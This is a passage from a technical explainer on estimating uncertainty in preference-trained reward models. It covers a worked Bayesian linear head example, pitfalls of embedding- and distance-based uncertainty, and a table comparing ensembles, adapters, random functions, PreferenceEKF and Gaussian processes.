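where the sum runs over the labelled comparisons, $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected options, and $\lambda$ reflects the uncertainty before any labels. Suppose the embedding has two numbers, speed and posture, and that 100 labelled pairs each differ by 1 in speed and not at all in posture. With $\lambda=1$, a change of 1 in speed has an uncertainty of $1/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.10, while a change of 1 in posture has an uncertainty of 1.

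This could expose the fast, fallen robot that every member of an ordinary ensemble overrates, because the formula depends only on which differences the labels cover, not on whether several networks would make the same mistake. An ensemble of linear heads with random functions and suitable noise in the labels would estimate the same kind of uncertainty. However, swapping the preferred and rejected options leaves $H$ unchanged, so contradictory answers reduce the uncertainty as much as consistent ones.

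These uncertainty estimates depend on the embedding. If posture never varied in the labelled clips, nothing in training pushed the network to represent it. The fallen robot may then have almost the same embedding as a good stride, and its uncertainty will be close to 0.10. Raw measurements avoid this problem but can give too much weight to irrelevant differences. In a camera image, moving the robot sideways changes thousands of pixels without affecting how well it walks, while a dragging foot changes only a few. Osband and colleagues give a simple linear example in which uncertainty based on how often similar inputs have occurred is unrelated to uncertainty about the best action.

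The reference point for measuring distance also matters. *Pessimism's Paradox* measures how far a reply's embedding is from the average embedding of a sample of training replies. If half the labelled clips showed standing robots and half showed robots lying down, the average might correspond to a crouch that no clip contained, so a crouching robot would count as very familiar. This problem may partly explain why disagreement and distance moved in opposite directions in that study. Measuring distance to the nearest labelled clips instead would avoid it.

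The options compare as follows:

| Method | Source of variety or uncertainty | Cost | Measured benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starts | Starting weights, order of labels | A full training run per member | Somewhat better joint predictions than one network |
| Bootstrapping | Different labels for each member | Each member misses about 37% of the labels | Helps if noise varies between inputs; no significant gain for Gleave and Irving |
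| More members | Nothing new | Grows with the number of members | Correlation with error rose from 0.25 with 3 to at most 0.36 with 42 |
| Separate pretraining | Different base models | A pretraining run per member | More variety than new fine-tuning seeds, but shared errors remain |
| Small heads | Random starting points | Under 1% more weights in the example above | Good with a base model already tuned on preferences |
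| Low-rank adapters | Small changes throughout the network | A full pass through the network per member | Better than heads with a general-purpose base model |
| Random functions | A fixed random network per member | A small extra network per member | Much better joint predictions in most tests |
| PreferenceEKF | Bell curve over 200 directions | About a fifth of a deep ensemble's time | Better predictions from 60 labels, similar policies |
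| Bayesian linear head | Differences that the labels don't cover | One matrix calculation | Best in most *RewardUQ* settings |
| Gaussian process | Distance from labelled examples | Grows with the cube of the number of labels | Asked for more ratings when a robot hand had to find a new grasp |
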